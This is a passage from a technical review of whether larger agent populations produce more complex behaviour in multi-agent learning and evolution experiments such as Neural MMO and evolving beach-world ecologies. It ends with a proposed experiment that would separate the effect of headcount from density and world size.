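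A comparison without combat avoids that problem. In the large world, a network trained only to forage survived for 356 steps on average, while the hand-written foraging bot survived for 3,224. Better foraging was clearly possible, but the network did not learn it even with up to 1,024 agents in the world.

Another experiment kept the limit at 256 agents and varied the number of maps. Agents trained on 16,384 maps defeated computer-controlled characters to take their equipment three times as often as agents trained on 32 maps. Training times were not exactly equal, but the result suggests that changing the environment can alter behaviour as much as changing the number of agents.

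Later Neural MMO results add little on this question. The 2023 competition, for example, kept the number of agents at 128 in both rounds. Suarez and colleagues had written in 2021 that "many problems do not require massive scale". They intended the largest worlds for combining several abilities over hours of play, as when a team trains together and then hunts for better armour, but no policy in their experiments managed this.

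### Evolution in worlds of different sizes

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated far more agents, over 60,000 in worlds of more than a million cells. They used mutation and selection instead of reinforcement learning. Each agent has its own small network, which stays fixed during the agent's life, and there is no reward. An agent that collects enough resources can copy itself, with small random changes to the copy's network. Networks that help agents survive and reproduce become more common.

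The main test took place on a beach. Agents need water, energy and biomass, a material that they must collect in order to reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changes, and an agent's biomass stays where it dies. A typical run went through these stages:

1. Agents on land died of thirst, while those in the sea multiplied.
2. Some wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died, which moved biomass from the sea to the land.
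3. The sea ran short of biomass, and the population shrank.
4. If the agents had a compass, some eventually evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. Without a compass, the population usually died out.

The researchers counted inland foraging as established once the loose biomass on land had fallen at least 10 percent from its peak. They ran each world size four times, for up to two million steps. The table shows the results for agents with a compass.

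| Cells per side | Agents at the start | Runs with inland foraging | Runs that died out | Average fall in biomass on land, where foraging began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 81.7% |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58.4% |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 44.5% |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 20.0% |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14.3% |

Inland foraging became more reliable as the world grew, but it cleared a smaller share of the land. One likely reason is that more of the land in a larger world is far from the water.

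Without a compass, every population died out in worlds of up to 512 cells a side. In worlds of 1,024 cells a side, all four populations survived to the end, and one evolved inland foraging.

A larger set of runs compared worlds of 128 and 512 cells a side, a 16-fold difference in both area and starting population. Populations died out at about 25 times the rate in the smaller worlds, and inland foraging appeared at about six times the rate in the larger ones. Bejjani and colleagues write at one point that inland foraging came sooner in small worlds, but their statistical analysis shows the opposite. Improving the agents' senses with a compass had a larger effect than increasing the world's size and population, raising the rate of inland foraging about 35-fold.

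As the worlds grew, the initial number of agents per cell stayed the same, but the area, total biomass, number of separate networks and number of mutations increased. Three experiments in the paper's appendices help separate the effects of these changes.

The first experiment kept the world at 256 cells a side and started it with between 128 and 8,192 agents. The starting number made no significant difference to how often inland foraging appeared or how often populations died out. But the experiment barely tested the effect of headcount over a whole run, because the food supply removed most of the difference in population size within 50,000 steps. Populations that started with 128 agents reached an average peak of 3,178, and those that started with 8,192 later peaked at 4,026, so a 64-fold difference shrank to 27 percent.

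The second experiment also kept the world at 256 cells a side but changed its resources. When the share of cells that started with biomass rose from one in 16 to one in two, the average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353, excluding runs that died out. Inland foraging became more consistent and extinction rarer. The larger population may not be the cause, because the worlds also had up to eight times as much biomass, which could keep a population alive longer and make trips inland more worthwhile.

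The third compared a few large worlds with many small ones. Bejjani and colleagues ran four worlds of 512 × 512 cells, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128, so each set had the same total area, resources and number of starting agents. Inland foraging appeared in all four of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. They conclude that a large world does not behave like the average of many small ones.

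That conclusion is reasonable, but a large world might still behave like several independent small ones, only one of which needs to succeed. Suppose a world of 128 cells a side has an even chance of evolving inland foraging. A world of 256 has four times the area, so the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15 in 16. For a world of 512, equivalent to 16 small ones, the chance would be over 99.99 percent. Those odds are close to the observed results.

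Independent luck can't be the whole explanation, because a success confined to one sixteenth of a large world could clear only about 6 percent of its land, less than the 10 percent required. Inland foraging must have spread or evolved in several places. In a connected world, unlike in sealed ones, a successful group can move into areas where others have died out. The large world's advantage may therefore come from having more chances and letting successes spread, without any new kind of interaction among thousands of agents.

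This advantage may not carry over to ordinary self-play. In an evolving population, each agent is a separate attempt at a solution, so more agents mean a wider search. When 128 agents share one network, they all supply data for a single solution. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that large worlds also preserve variety, because a successful mutant takes longer to spread across them. This delay doesn't occur with a shared network, because each update reaches every agent at once.

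### The same behaviour in a population 58 times as large

Bejjani and colleagues also ran all-ocean worlds where agents could attack one another. Agents with vision behaved much the same in worlds of every size. Their average population rose from 1,092 in worlds 128 cells a side to 63,198 in worlds 1,024 cells a side, while the space per agent stayed at 15 to 17 cells. Eating took up 54 percent of their actions in the smallest worlds and 50 percent in the largest, though one unusual run accounts for most of that difference. Each attack killed an average of 0.78 agents in the smallest worlds and 0.73 in the largest.

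The researchers emphasise that behaviour was more consistent from run to run in larger worlds. That helps anyone running such experiments, but it does not show that larger populations evolve more complex behaviour. These averages could also miss rare behaviours, such as a new tactic in one corner of the map.

Agents without vision did change with the size of the world, apparently for a reason unrelated to the number of agents. They tended to use their compass to gather in the corners. Every world has four corners, so the corners make up a smaller part of a larger world. The share of all biomass that these agents held in their bodies fell from 35 percent in the smallest worlds to 15 percent in the largest.

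### More policies without more players

Studies of artificial languages can vary the number of policies while keeping the number of agents fixed. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents see the same scene. The speaker refers to an object in the scene with one of 100 initially meaningless symbols, and the listener must identify the object. After each round, both agents update their own networks, and the listener also learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol.

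The researchers trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with an average of 100,000 interactions per agent. Every interaction had only two participants.

| Agents in the population | Successful interactions | Chance that two agents choose the same symbol for the same object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Increasing the number of policies a hundredfold barely changed how far the agents shared a language. Success fell slightly, perhaps because a convention takes longer to spread through a larger population.

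Changing who spoke to whom mattered far more. In a separate test with ten agents, five always spoke and five always listened. They still succeeded in 97.9 percent of interactions, but two speakers chose the same symbol only 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent when every agent took both roles. The listeners had learned a separate code for each speaker. But Toquebiau and colleagues limited messages to a single symbol, so their results don't show whether a larger population would develop a more systematic grammar.

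In Weng and Lee's prisoner's dilemma, the ten groups with separate networks were less sensitive to exploration than the single shared network, but they also cooperated much less to begin with. To find the point where cooperation collapsed, Weng and Lee used a threshold of 55 percent cooperation for the single network and only 15 percent for the ten.

These results, and the four-game study in which extra policies helped in only two games, suggest that the number of policies has no consistent effect of its own. Any test of whether the number of agents matters still needs to hold the number of policies fixed, because the number of policies could explain the results of the 2019 tournaments.

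### Why large groups may need to start small

Large groups may also fail to learn behaviors that their environment makes possible. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found this in three simple games, using separate networks for the agents, in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, two teams competed for resources and could kill an opponent by surrounding it. Large teams trained from scratch with a standard method mostly stayed near where they started and rarely cooperated or fought. In another game, 24 agents should have spread out over 24 food sites, but only one reached a site in an example episode.

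Long and colleagues' solution was to start with a small group and enlarge it in stages:

1. Train several small groups separately.
2. Combine the groups in different pairs, which doubles the number of agents.
3. Continue training each combination in the larger game.
4. Keep the combinations that do best there, and repeat until the group is large enough.

Step 4 includes selection because Long and colleagues found that agents that do well in a small group are not always the best to carry into a larger one. Their success can depend on behavior that stops working when there are more agents.

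In a game of sheep and wolves, training started with three sheep and two wolves and ended with 24 sheep and 16 wolves. With six sheep and four wolves, a simpler version that only cloned every agent at each stage did about as well as training from scratch, but it did much better with larger groups. In the largest game, sheep trained with selection earned ten times as much reward against wolves trained by the full method as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several attempts, since the method trained nine combinations at each later stage and kept two.

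The agents learned to gather for protection and to spread out over food sites. These are sensible responses to the games' rewards, and Long and colleagues leave "swarm intelligence" as a hope for future work. Their results weaken the negative evidence from Neural MMO, because 1,024 agents that fail to learn anything new may just need an easier start to training.

### What changed along with headcount

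The table sets out the main comparisons. For the beach worlds, the first row gives starting numbers and the second gives average peak populations.

| Comparison | Agents in one world | Held fixed | Changed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural MMO tournaments, 2019 | Up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 | Experience per policy | Density, number of policies, total experience |
| Neural MMO exploration, 2021 | Up to 4, 32 or 256 | Number of policies, training time | Density, probably experience |
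| Neural MMO large maps, 2021 | Up to 256 or 1,024 | Number of policies | Area, density, training horizon, batch size |
| Beach worlds of different sizes | 128 to 32,768 | Starting density | Area, number of policies, total biomass |
| Beach worlds with different resources | 1,608 to 5,353 | Area | Density, number of policies, total biomass |
| Language game | 2 | Experience per agent | Number of policies |

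Density is the simplest explanation for the exploration results. An agent that needs eight forest tiles must travel further when its neighbours have stripped the nearest ones, but it would also have to if those tiles had never been there. Four agents on a map with very little food might learn to explore as widely as 256 agents on a richer one. If so, a designer could get the same behaviour by making food scarcer, without adding agents.

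A second possibility is that other agents create a kind of scarcity that a designer can't easily copy. Neighbours move, learn and respond, so the location of the remaining food keeps changing. But a few learning neighbours on a small map could have the same effect. For the number of agents itself to matter, distant agents would have to affect one another, for example through prices, reputations, migration or techniques that spread by imitation. Of these, Neural MMO's foragers had only movement across the map.

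### An experiment that would isolate headcount

A better test would reach the same number of agents in two ways, by raising density and by enlarging the world. The table shows a small version of this test.

| Condition | Agents per world | Tiles per world | Tiles per agent | Worlds running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 1,024 | 128 | 16 |
| Crowded | 128 | 1,024 | 8 | 1 |
| Sparse | 8 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 16 |
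| Large | 128 | 16,384 | 128 | 1 |

Every condition would have 128 agents in total, so each would produce the same number of observations per step. Researchers would also keep the number of policies, the batch size and the food available per agent the same. The worlds would wrap around at the edges so agents couldn't gather in corners.

The number of agents would best explain a behaviour that appeared only in the crowded and large conditions. The size of the world would best explain one that appeared only in the sparse and large conditions, and density would best explain one that appeared only in the crowded condition. A behaviour that appeared only in the large condition would need both many agents and plenty of room, as one might expect of long-distance trade.

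Researchers need to test the effect of the number of policies separately, which they could do by repeating all four conditions with one, eight and 128 policies. Even in the small condition, each world could draw its eight players from a population of 128 policies.

Researchers could test whether a large world only offers more chances for a lucky discovery by dividing it into 16 regions with solid walls, then repeating the run with gates in the walls. The walled version would show how often at least one region makes the discovery by itself. If the gates only helped a discovery spread, it would arise about as often in both versions. If contact between regions created new problems to solve, the version with gates should also produce behaviours that no sealed region did.

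After training, researchers would have to test policies from every condition in the same worlds, among unfamiliar agents, with populations of both 8 and 128. Otherwise agents trained in crowded worlds might win only because the test was crowded. Researchers would also need to decide in advance which behaviours to count, since average lifetime can fall as agents improve. Half of the training runs could use a plain foraging world, and half a world where agents can build things that last and trade. If competition magnifies what an environment offers, as Suarez and colleagues argue, extra agents should make more difference in the world with building and trade.

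The main experiment would take 240 runs, covering four conditions, three numbers of policies, two kinds of world and ten random seeds. If each run took a day on one machine, as in Neural MMO's 2021 exploration test, the total would be 240 machine-days, although runs with 128 separate networks would take longer. Testing the large condition fairly would also require some runs that start with a few agents and add more in stages. An experiment with 128 agents would still provide little evidence about societies of thousands, but researchers could extend the same design to 1,024 agents if the first results justified it.
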